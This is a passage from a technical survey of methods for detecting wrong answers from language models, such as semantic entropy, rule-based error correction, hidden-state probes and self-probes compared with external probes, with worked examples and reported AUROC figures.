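where n is the number of labelled answers. The second term grows with n, so a firm that labels four times as many answers has to double the samples per question just to keep that term steady.

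In an experiment with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, estimating the probabilities this way lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. QueRE's AUROC on this task was only 0.589 to begin with, and guessing scores 0.5, so a drop of 0.02 would be over a fifth of its lead over guessing. The researchers also drew their samples from probabilities that the interface had already given them. A firm without those probabilities would have to send real requests. With 50 questions and ten samples each, that means 500 short queries for every answer it checks.

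The method can use fewer questions. For LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions reached an AUROC of about 0.90, against 0.95 for the full set. Sam and colleagues warn that the method depends on replies that vary in a meaningful way, which very weak models may not give. For example, if a model always answers "yes" to "Are you sure?", that question gives the detector no useful information.

### Agreement among sampled answers

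Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answer keeps changing. A detector can use this consistency to judge answers without any training.

The simplest version samples ten answers to the question and counts how many match the one the user would see. Counting exact matches works for a single letter or number but fails for sentences, because "1986" and "The museum opened in 1986" give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, compares meanings instead. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the method into sampling the answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups.

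The detector groups answers using a model that tests for entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The detector compares each answer in turn with the existing groups and starts a new group if none fits. Checking both directions keeps vague and specific answers apart. "It opened in May 1986" entails "It opened in 1986", but the second doesn't entail the first, so a strict version puts them in separate groups even though both are right.

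*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, gives the version that works by counting. With K sampled answers, the share of group k and the entropy are

pₖ = (number of answers in group k) / K

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose the firm's model answers the museum question ten times. Six answers say 1986, three say 1987 and one says 1985. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with natural logarithms

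H = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

Entropy for ten answers is highest when they all differ, at log 10, or 2.30. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten answers gave 1986 in different wordings, entropy based on exact matches would be 2.30, but semantic entropy would be 0.

The entropy is a score for the question, so it is 0.90 whether the user sees "1986" or "1987". To score a particular answer, the firm can use the share of that answer's group, which is 0.6 for 1986 and 0.3 for 1987.

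*ShED-HD* (2025) notes that the counting version of semantic entropy works with black-box models. The standard version, used in the *OpenHalDet* benchmark, weights each answer by the probability the base model gave it. It therefore needs token probabilities as well as the answers, so it doesn't work with black-box models.

#### The cost of sampling

Generating ten samples takes ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the entailment checks. Taking fewer samples makes the estimate worse. In the museum example, two random samples agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so a detector with only two samples would give an entropy of 0 nearly half the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to make do with fewer samples. Its method treats the true shares as unknown, updates which values are still plausible after each sample, and estimates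 the entropy from those values.

The accuracy of semantic entropy depends heavily on the task. In tests by Sam and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 for LLaMA3-70B on CommonsenseQA and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 on maths problems. On SQuAD it was between 0.50 and 0.53 for all five models, which is hardly better than guessing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself, because small changes to the model can shift the probabilities it uses.

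#### Errors that never change

The most serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses wrong answers the model gives every time. If all ten samples give the wrong date 1987, the entropy is 0 and the detector assigns the answer its lowest possible risk. Semantic entropy was designed to catch confabulations, which are made-up answers that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model learned a false date from its training data, drawing more samples will not reveal the error.

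*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and examines how common they are in models of different sizes. As models get larger, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, but self-consistent errors stay about as common or even increase. Say a small model makes 60 varying errors and 40 consistent ones in a thousand answers, and a larger one makes 20 and 40. The larger model makes fewer errors, but this method misses two-thirds of them, up from 40%. A firm that measured its detector on the small model would overestimate how well it works on the large one.

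All four types of detector in that study had trouble with self-consistent errors, so the problem isn't limited to sampling methods. The study also found that different models often make different consistent errors. A second model may well answer 1986 where the first always answers 1987. This is one reason to include an outside model in the check, as a correctness model does by design.

### Error detection and correction rules

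Error detection and correction rules (EDCR) produce a yes-or-no decision with a human-readable reason, whereas the methods so far produce a score. Researchers developed them for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of labels. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews the approach and proves when it can work.

Their running example is an image model that labels cars by make and country. If it labels a car both "toyota" and "us", something is probably wrong. A detection rule has the form

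error(X) ← pred_α(X) ∧ (cond₁(X) ∨ cond₂(X) ∨ …)

which means that if the model gives input X the label α, and at least one of the listed conditions is true, the rule flags the label as an error. Here α is "toyota" and the condition is that the model has also said "us". A correction rule replaces the label:

corr_β(X) ← cond(X) ∧ pred_α(X)

For the car, β might be "dodge". A full correction rule can list several such pairs of a condition and an old label.

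People propose the conditions, and an algorithm uses labelled data to pick the useful ones. Conditions can come from knowledge of the subject, from the base model's other labels, or from other models. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, by Xi, Scaria and colleagues, applies the method to models that use GPS data to classify travel as walking, cycling, driving, or taking a bus or train. One set of conditions came from separate classifiers that each recognise one type of travel. Another condition was true when the speed exceeded a limit taken from the training data. None of these conditions requires the base model's weights.

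#### Choosing the conditions

The algorithm builds a detection rule for one label at a time. It starts with no conditions and a limit ε on how much the rule may reduce recall, the share of true members of a class that the model finds. At each step, it considers the conditions that would keep the rule within the limit and adds the one that lets the rule catch the most real errors. It stops when no remaining condition would keep the rule within the limit. With 1,000 real car journeys in the data and ε at 0.05, the finished rule for "drive" can wrongly flag at most 50 of them. The running time grows in proportion to the number of samples and the square of the number of conditions, so learning takes little computation.

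#### When a rule can help

Precision is the share of the model's "toyota" labels that are right. Call it P, and say that the condition holds for a share q of those labels, with an error rate of e among them. Shakarian and colleagues prove that discarding the flagged labels changes precision by

[q / (1 − q)] × [e − (1 − P)]

The model's usual error rate for that label is 1 − P, so the rule raises precision if and only if the model is wrong more often than that when the condition holds.

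For example, a model might assign 100 "toyota" labels, of which 80 are right. If the condition holds for ten of the labels and seven of those are wrong, the formula gives a precision gain of (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.056. Counting gives the same result, since 77 of the remaining 90 labels are right and precision rises from 0.80 to 0.856. Discarding labels can never raise recall, and here the rule also discards three right labels. If the data contains 100 real Toyotas, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.77.

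The theorem does not assume that the conditions are independent of each other or of the errors. It follows from simple counting, so it holds for any dataset, but only testing can show whether a condition's error rate stays high on new data. The firm can still use the theorem as a quick check. If the model's usual error rate is 9%, a condition under which it errs 8% of the time is useless, however sensible it sounds.

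#### Why replacing a label is harder

Knowing that a label is wrong does not tell the firm which label is right, unless there are only two possible labels. Suppose three of the ten flagged cars are Toyotas, five are Dodges and two are something else. Relabelling all ten as "dodge" gets five right instead of three. But if 85 of the model's own 100 "dodge" labels are right, adding these ten lowers the label's precision from 85% to 82% (90 out of 110). Shakarian and colleagues prove that, in general, a label's precision cannot rise if the new labels are right less often than the model's own uses of that label.

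A well-trained classifier has already picked the most likely label, so its second choice is usually worse, even when the first is doubtful. *Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), a set of lecture slides, reports much larger gains from correction on two-label tasks than on tasks with more labels. One of the two-label cases is *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (2024), where rules with conditions taken from other models correct a main model's forecasts of sudden price rises.

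In the GPS study, Xi and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flags that mark real errors with the share of errors that the rules catch. F1 was between 0.875 and 0.984 across three base models. Correction raised overall accuracy from 74.7% to 76.0% for one model and from 75.1% to 76.3% for another, but the third stayed at 75.5%.

Detection worked best on that third model, where the rules caught 98% of errors with almost no false alarms. If those rates hold on the same test data, withholding the flagged results would leave about three-quarters of all results, with an accuracy of around 99%. In this case the rules are far more useful for filtering results than for correcting labels.

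A detector can also combine error rules from several models. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes a system that learns error rules for a group of image models, then decides which labels to trust from each model. It tries to keep as many labels as possible without contradictions, and it outperformed the individual models on many test sets. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) uses a single consistency check, that no object has two labels at once, and relies on the learned rules for everything else.

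#### Rules for language models

Free text has no fixed list of labels, so a firm has to find conditions that it can check automatically. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that turns maths word problems into equations. Some conditions describe the equations, such as "between four and five equations" or the number of additions. Others measure how much ten sampled answers disagree, so agreement is one input among many. The learning algorithm picks the ranges that best separate wrong outputs from right ones. According to the paper, about 100 labelled problems are enough, far fewer than the 10,000 used for a correctness model.

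When a rule fires, the system sends the problem to a stronger model with a note about what looked wrong. On GSM8K, the small base model, Phi-3, was right 52.2% of the time. Sending 43% of the problems to GPT-4o raised that to 74.4%. A comparison method that sent every problem reached 83.8%, so sending a random 43% would have given roughly 66%. On DRAW-1K, a set of algebra problems, the system sent 36% and reached 85.7%, compared with about 81% for a random 36%. The rules pick out problems that need help more often than chance would, but they also miss many.

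Someone who knows the task has to write the candidate conditions by hand. Yang and colleagues call this a limitation, especially for tasks where nobody can say in advance what an error looks like. With equations, software can count structural features and a solver can test the result. The firm has far fewer conditions to choose from for an answer like "The museum opened in 1987", though it could check whether a retrieved document gives a different year or whether a second model disagrees.

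## Building a detector from the base model's own signals

When the firm's model writes that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, it also computes a probability for every token and a hidden state for every token at every layer. A detector can reuse these numbers. The detectors that need the least compute use only the token probabilities and require no training. The most elaborate ones are trained networks with millions of parameters that read many layers and tokens at once.

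### Token probabilities

A confidence score can be a simple summary of the answer's token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a detector usually uses the average logprob or the lowest token probability instead. For the earlier three-token answer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average logprob is −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.71, and the lowest probability is 0.5.

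Nobody has to train this detector, because the base model learned to produce the probabilities during its own training.

Token probabilities can mislead because they measure how likely the wording is, and a fact can have many wordings. If the model might begin a sentence with "The museum", "It" or "Bob Marley's home", each opening gets a modest probability even when the date that follows is not in doubt. Orgad and colleagues scored answers by their lowest logit, first over the whole response and then over only the tokens that state the answer. On TriviaQA, using only the answer tokens raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On Winobias, which tests how a model interprets pronouns, it lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53.

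A model can also be confident and wrong, and no choice of tokens fixes that. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that an answer's average logprob had an AUROC of only 0.51 on TruthfulQA, 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.56 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence about deployment because that test used teacher forcing.

With labels, a firm can use the same probabilities to detect errors more accurately. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a logistic regression on several statistics of the logprobs, including their minimum, their variance and whether they rise or fall through the answer. This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.76 on HaluBench but left it at 0.52 on RAGTruth. The HaluBench gain may come from wording, because the text-only control did about as well in the paper's main results.

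### Asking the model whether it is right

P(True) puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks the base model whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of "yes":

p = P("yes" | x, y, "Is this answer correct?")

It takes one extra pass through the model and generates no text. It needs no training because it relies on whatever ability the model already has to judge an answer.

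That ability is often poor. In tests by Orgad's group, P(True) scored 0.66 on TriviaQA for Mistral but 0.45 on Winobias and 0.48 on maths, both slightly worse than guessing. The model is judging its own answer, so if it learned the wrong date from its training data, such as that the museum opened in 1987, it will probably approve that date as readily as it produced it.

Models can also favor one verdict. Campos and colleagues asked two models to judge their own programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B approved 72% of its programs on BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, though only 40% passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b approved only 45% of its programs, though 80% passed. The researchers made gpt-oss answer without its usual reasoning, which lowered its accuracy somewhat. A constant bias towards one verdict distorts the probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily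 change how they rank the programs. Qwen's probability of "yes" still reached an AUROC of 0.815 on LiveCodeBench, close to the 0.844 of a trained probe.

P(True) works worst on long answers, where a single "yes" has to cover many claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that asking the model about its own errors worked somewhat on short answers but gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones.

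### Building a linear probe

A probe needs labelled answers, but it can detect patterns that do not appear in the model's output. The firm first splits the earlier graded dataset by question into training, validation and test sets. For each answer, it then saves the hidden state h at every layer for one token, such as the last.

It then fits a separate logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), for each layer. This time p is the probability that the answer is correct, so the error score is 1 − p. The fitting procedure looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

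−(1/n) Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part grows when the probe gives a low probability to the label that turned out to be true. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because a probe has so many weights. With 4,096 of them, it can almost always fit 1,024 answers perfectly, even with random labels, so its accuracy on the training set doesn't show how well it will do on new answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured the penalty's effect on three instruction-tuned models and three datasets. Making it 1,000 times stronger than a common default raised the average AUROC of the best layer's probe from 0.935 to 0.957. Compressing the hidden state to three numbers first worked better with 200 labelled examples or fewer, but the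 full hidden state worked better with 500 or more.

#### Choosing the layer

The firm compares the layers on the validation questions and keeps the best one. It should not use the test questions for this, because the highest score among 32 probes is partly due to luck and would overstate the chosen probe's accuracy.

Among three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Lee's group found the best layer to be number 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. These were the average AUROCs:

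| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Average of probes on the five best layers | 0.954 |

The middle layer is a reasonable default, but the best layer also depends on the data. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) found that on questions about film roles, the strongest signal in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was in the final layers, not near layer 18. Trying every layer is quick; Lee and colleagues scored all the layers with 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

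#### Setting the threshold

The probe's output becomes a decision only when the firm picks a threshold, which it should do on validation answers. If a delivered wrong answer costs 1 and withholding any answer costs μ, the expected cost of delivering is 1 − p. The firm should therefore withhold the answer whenever

1 − p > μ

If withholding an answer does a fifth as much harm as delivering a wrong one, the firm withholds answers with p below 0.8. This rule works only if p is well calibrated. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) recalibrated their probes on separate data with isotonic regression, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies without reversing the order of the scores. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, their system withheld 8.7% of its answers, including 32% of the wrong ones. About half of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 14%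 of all answers.

### A toy probe in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that the firm had six labelled answers:

| Answer | h₁ | h₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | correct |
| B | 2 | 1 | correct |
| C | 0 | −1 | correct |
| D | 2 | 3 | wrong |
| E | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| F | −2 | −1 | wrong |

The correct answers average (2, 1) and the wrong ones (0, 1). The difference between the averages, (2, 0), is the mean shift. A detector that uses only this direction ranks answers by h₁. It puts A above all the wrong answers, but B ties with D, and C falls below D. Counting ties as half, it gets 7 of the 9 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.78.

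The second number, h₂, helps even though its average is the same for both groups and its AUROC by itself is 0.5. Inside each group, h₂ rises and falls with h₁, perhaps because both depend on the topic of the question, so subtracting it removes that variation. With w = (2, −2) and b = 0, every correct answer scores 2 and every wrong one −2, so p is 0.88 for A, B and C and 0.12 for D, E and F, which gives an AUROC of 1.

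The penalty is necessary because the weights (20, −20) would fit these six answers even better, and (200, −200) better still. Without it, the weights would grow without limit and every probability would approach 0 or 1.

On new answers the probe will be less certain:

| New answer | h₁ | h₂ | w·h + b | p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | correct |
| H | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | correct |
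| I | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | correct |
| J | 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 | wrong |
| K | −1 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.05 | wrong |

A threshold of 0.5 flags both wrong answers and answer I, which is right, while a threshold of 0.42 flags only the two wrong ones. Five answers are far too few to choose between those thresholds, so the validation set has to contain a fair number of errors.

Real hidden states show much the same pattern as the toy example. Across three base models and three datasets, Lee's group got an average AUROC of 0.834 from the mean shift alone and 0.952 from the full probe. When they removed the mean shift from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499. As with h₂, the rest of the hidden state helps only in combination with the mean shift.

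Those experiments used answers written in advance. When the researchers applied a direction learned this way to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477. A firm should therefore fit its probe on its own model's answers, even if the results on ready-made pairs look good.

### Which token to read

A response of 50 tokens has 50 hidden states per layer, and they are not equally useful. Orgad's group trained probes at many positions and found the strongest signal at what they call the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is right if somebody altered them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". These are the AUROCs, with the best layer for each position:

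| Token | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving from the last token of the response to the answer token added 0.02 to 0.18. This is often a larger gain than Lee and colleagues got from a better layer or a stronger penalty, though the datasets differ. Once the model goes on to write "an iconic city" after its answer, its hidden states must also carry the information it needs for the next words.

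The detector first has to find the answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model with a few worked examples to extract the answer, which adds a model call for every response. *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses feature attribution, a set of techniques that estimate how much each part of a text contributed to a result, to pick out the tokens that matter most for the facts. It then analyses the hidden states of those tokens as a sequence. The last token may be enough for a short answer or a response that ends with the code. Campos's group found that a probe on the last token of the code did as well as a probe on a separate pass in which the model judged its program.

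#### Before and after the answer

A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question can predict failure before the model has written anything, but it has less information than a probe that runs after the answer. It can detect that the model is unreliable on museum dates, but it cannot predict whether this attempt will produce 1986 or 1987.

Alkiek's group compared probes before and after the answer on Qwen 3.5 4B. On MedQA, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a set of general reasoning problems, the scores were 0.81 and 0.92. The gap is smaller on BBH because the difficulty is easier to detect from the question. A classifier that read only the question's text scored 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA, where success depends more on whether the model has learned the fact.

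These scores come from a model that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, before fitting the probes, so that its hidden states would predict correctness better. Fine-tuning raised the after-answer probe's score on MedQA by 0.12, so without it the probe would have scored about 0.71. The before-answer probe gained at most 0.04. Fine-tuning changed the accuracy of the model's answers by no more than 1.7 percentage points, but a firm that wants its base model unchanged can't use this step.

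#### Long answers

If two of the 30 claims in a biography are wrong, a single score for the whole text cannot identify them. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* score every token as the model writes it. To create the training labels, the researchers checked responses against web searches and marked invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

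*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) tested probes on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample several answers and used up to 100 times fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs), so their main advantage is that they need less compute. They need less because they use hidden states the model has already computed and require no extra samples.

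### Reading many layers and tokens at once

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built ACT-ViT, a detector that uses the hidden states from every layer and token, so nobody needs to know in advance which layer and token matter. Its input is the activation tensor, a block of numbers with one axis for layers, one for tokens and one for the entries of each hidden state. ACT-ViT treats this tensor like an image in which each pair of layer and token is a pixel and the hidden state replaces the pixel's colour.

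For 50 layers, 512 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the block takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, so ACT-ViT first shrinks it to a grid of 8 layers by 100 tokens by keeping only the largest values in each region. A linear map then shortens the vectors, and a vision transformer, a network designed for images, divides the grid into patches and combines them into one score. Each base model has its own linear map, but the rest is shared, so the network can train on data from several models.

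The researchers tested three base models on five datasets. ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 combinations together, beat the best earlier method in 14 of them, by about 0.03 on average. A version trained on one model and one dataset at a time, which is closer to what the firm would have, beat the selected linear probe in 11 of 15, and its average lead was about 0.02.

Some of this lead arises because the linear probes were limited to the first three and last three tokens of the response, which often left out the answer token. On TriviaQA, ACT-ViT scored 0.84 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama 3, while the linear probes by Orgad's group, which read the exact answer token, had scored 0.85 and 0.83. The test sets may differ slightly, but the scores suggest that ACT-ViT helps mainly by finding the right place to read without an extra model call. Extra capacity alone helped little, since an ordinary neural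 network on the same shrunken block often scored lower than the linear probe.

#### Hidden states and attention together

Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu's detector, combines hidden states with attention weights. It compresses the sequence of hidden states to a fixed length, for example 192 positions. One part of the network then detects irregularities between neighbouring positions, and another summarises the whole sequence. The attention weights form a square map for each attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel. Gnosis shrinks each map and extracts features such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. It then combines the hidden-state and attention summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

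For Qwen3 1.7B the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Competition maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Small neural network on one token's hidden state | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Gnosis's lead of 0.09 to 0.16 over the single-token probe is much larger than ACT-ViT's, and a long chain of mathematical reasoning could plausibly leave traces that one token cannot contain. But the comparison covers only one small base model, and the probe read only the final token, so we don't know how Gnosis would compare with a well-tuned linear probe at the answer token.

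### Spread among several samples

EigenScore applies the idea behind semantic entropy to hidden states, and so avoids the need to group answers by meaning. The detector samples m answers to the question and takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each. In the form that Campos and colleagues describe, it then computes

E = (1/m) log det(C + αI)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how far the m hidden states spread in each direction, and αI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant (det) is the product of the variances along the main directions. In two dimensions, variances of 4 and 1 give a determinant of 4, while variances of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.04. A high score means that the answers' hidden states differ a lot, which suggests the model is unsure.

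EigenScore needs no training labels, but like semantic entropy it scores the question rather than the answer, and it misses errors the model repeats every time. In tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, it scored 0.59 on TruthfulQA and 0.50 on both RAGTruth and HaluBench. TruthfulQA is a poor test for it, because it pairs a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the spread of new samples does not distinguish them. Campos's group tested EigenScore on a fairer task, predicting which programming problems a model would solve, and found no consistent advantage over signals from a single pass.

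### Finding the directions that carry the verdict

A linear probe finds directions in the hidden state that correlate with correctness in the training data, some of which may be unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the directions that play a causal role and using only those. Campos and colleagues adapted the method to programs that a model writes and then judges.

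The model reads a programming problem and a program, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the program is correct. The detector's task is to predict whether that answer is right, so a "No" counts as right when the program is faulty.

To find the directions, the researchers run the model on two programs. They stop the first run at a chosen layer, replace part of its hidden state with the matching part from the second run, and let it continue. If the first run now gives the second program's verdict, the replaced part controls the verdict. As a formula:

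h_new = h_first + RRᵀ(h_second − h_first)

R contains the directions to replace, and everything outside them stays the same. In two dimensions, if R contains only the first axis, swapping from (2, 0) into (−1, 3) gives (2, 3).

Nobody knows the right directions beforehand, so the method learns them. Campos and colleagues used six directions per layer and trained R on pairs drawn from 1,024 programs that the model had judged correctly. They kept the base model's weights frozen and adjusted R until the swap made the first run produce the second program's verdict. The answer therefore had to flip when the two verdicts differed and stay the same when they matched.

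The researchers built two detectors from this result. Counterfactual simulation inserts a new program's six numbers into 16 stored runs and checks how consistently those runs then produce that program's verdict, which takes 16 extra passes through the model. A value probe is a logistic regression that predicts "Yes" or "No" from the six numbers alone. Its confidence score is |p − ½|, where p is the predicted probability of "Yes", so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.45 and a probability of 0.55 gives 0.05.

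These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict is right, on the same kind of data as in training. The second set for each model averages over Python, C++ and Java:

| Detector | Qwen3-Coder: LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder: three languages | gpt-oss: LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss: three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.829 | 0.774 |
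| Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| Value probe | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.695 | 0.713 |

Neither causal method is consistently better than the ordinary probe here, and on gpt-oss the value probe is clearly worse. The argument for the causal methods is that causal directions should hold up better when the data changes. They did for one of the two models when the programming language changed.

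The reasoning behind the method also has a gap, because directions that control a verdict need not contain information about whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, the swap changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but when the programming language changed, a value probe on those directions did no better than one on random directions. The method also takes more work to set up than a linear probe. Learning the directions took several hours of GPU time per layer, compared with seconds for the linear probe, and the firm needs software that can change hidden states as well as read them.

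### Whether a more complex probe pays off

The evidence conflicts on whether complex probes work better than simple ones. Lee and colleagues built twelve probes that were more complicated than their linear probe to test specific ideas, and none beat the linear probe's AUROC of 0.952. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network of 256 units changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A published method that learns which layers to attend to scored 0.928. The paper tested the probes on ready-made answers, which put some of the published methods at a disadvantage because they were designed for text that the model writes itself.

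Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, reached a similar conclusion on RAGTruth. They traced much of the leading detectors' performance to a spurious pattern in the data. Once they controlled for it, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes and required extensive tuning.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own results give little support for the extra complexity of their DRIFT probe. DRIFT takes the hidden states at four layers, computes the differences between every pair, and feeds 49,164 numbers into a logistic regression. Averaged over twelve models, a simpler version that just joined hidden states from the same part of the network scored 0.883 on HaluBench, while DRIFT scored 0.879. On TruthfulQA, the simpler version scored 0.718 and DRIFT scored 0.669.

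By contrast, Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, argue that linear probes capture nonlinear structure in the deeper layers poorly. Lee's group reports that Liang and Wang's neural probes beat linear ones at judging individual tokens in free-form text, and attributes the disagreement to the difference in task.

That explanation also fits the other results. Lee and colleagues used short, ready-made answers and read the last token, so their detectors did not have to search for the error. ACT-ViT and Gnosis gained most on responses that the model wrote itself, where the useful signal can be anywhere. In that case, a complex detector helps by finding the useful positions and combining them, and a nonlinear classifier on one hidden state adds little.

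A firm whose model gives short answers can therefore start with a linear probe on the answer token, using strong regularization and a layer chosen on validation questions. If the model writes long chains of reasoning, or if the answer tokens are hard to locate, ACT-ViT or Gnosis is worth trying, with the tuned linear probe as the baseline.

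## Testing whether the internals add anything

A self-probe (a probe on the base model's own hidden states) can predict errors without using information private to that model. Suppose it gives the museum question a low score. The hidden state may show that the model has failed to recall the date. Or it may show only that the question asks for an obscure date, which most models get wrong. Another language model's hidden states for the same question would also show that the date is obscure.

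If the probe succeeds by detecting how difficult the input is, the firm can build an equally good detector from a second, downloaded model, without access to the base model's internals. To test this, it can train an external probe, which reads the second model's hidden states for the same input, and compare it with the self-probe, which reads the base model's. Both probes learn from the same labels to predict whether the base model is right, but only the self-probe can use information private to the base model.

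### The case against private information

Xiao and colleagues, who built the correctness models described earlier, also tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B was right about itself 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B was right about Llama3-70B 78.2% of the time.

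Always predicting success would do about as well, since Llama3-70B answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so the AUROCs are more informative:

| Model making the prediction | Llama3-70B's answers: question only | Qwen2.5-72B's answers: question only | Llama3-70B's answers: response shown | Qwen2.5-72B's answers: response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
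| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen judges answers better than Llama in every column, including Llama's own answers. If self-knowledge mattered most, each model would be the better judge of its own answers. Qwen's lead grows when the response is visible because it can answer more of the questions correctly. The question-only results show a slight sign of self-knowledge, with Qwen leading by 0.031 on its own answers and by only 0.006 on Llama's, but with about 3,500 test questions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

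Untrained models showed no advantage either. When five models judged one another's answers, Qwen3-8B was the best judge, but it did worst on its own answers (AUROC 0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the others'). This fits the earlier point that a model tends to approve its own mistakes.

These experiments test something different from probing. The models read text and answered "yes" or "no", and fine-tuning changed their weights. A probe reads the hidden states of the unmodified model, which may contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. Training on 10,000 graded answers may also teach an outside model so much about the target's record that private information adds little.

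### Self-probes against external probes

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with probes in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as base models. Three of their datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two test maths (MATH and GSM1K).

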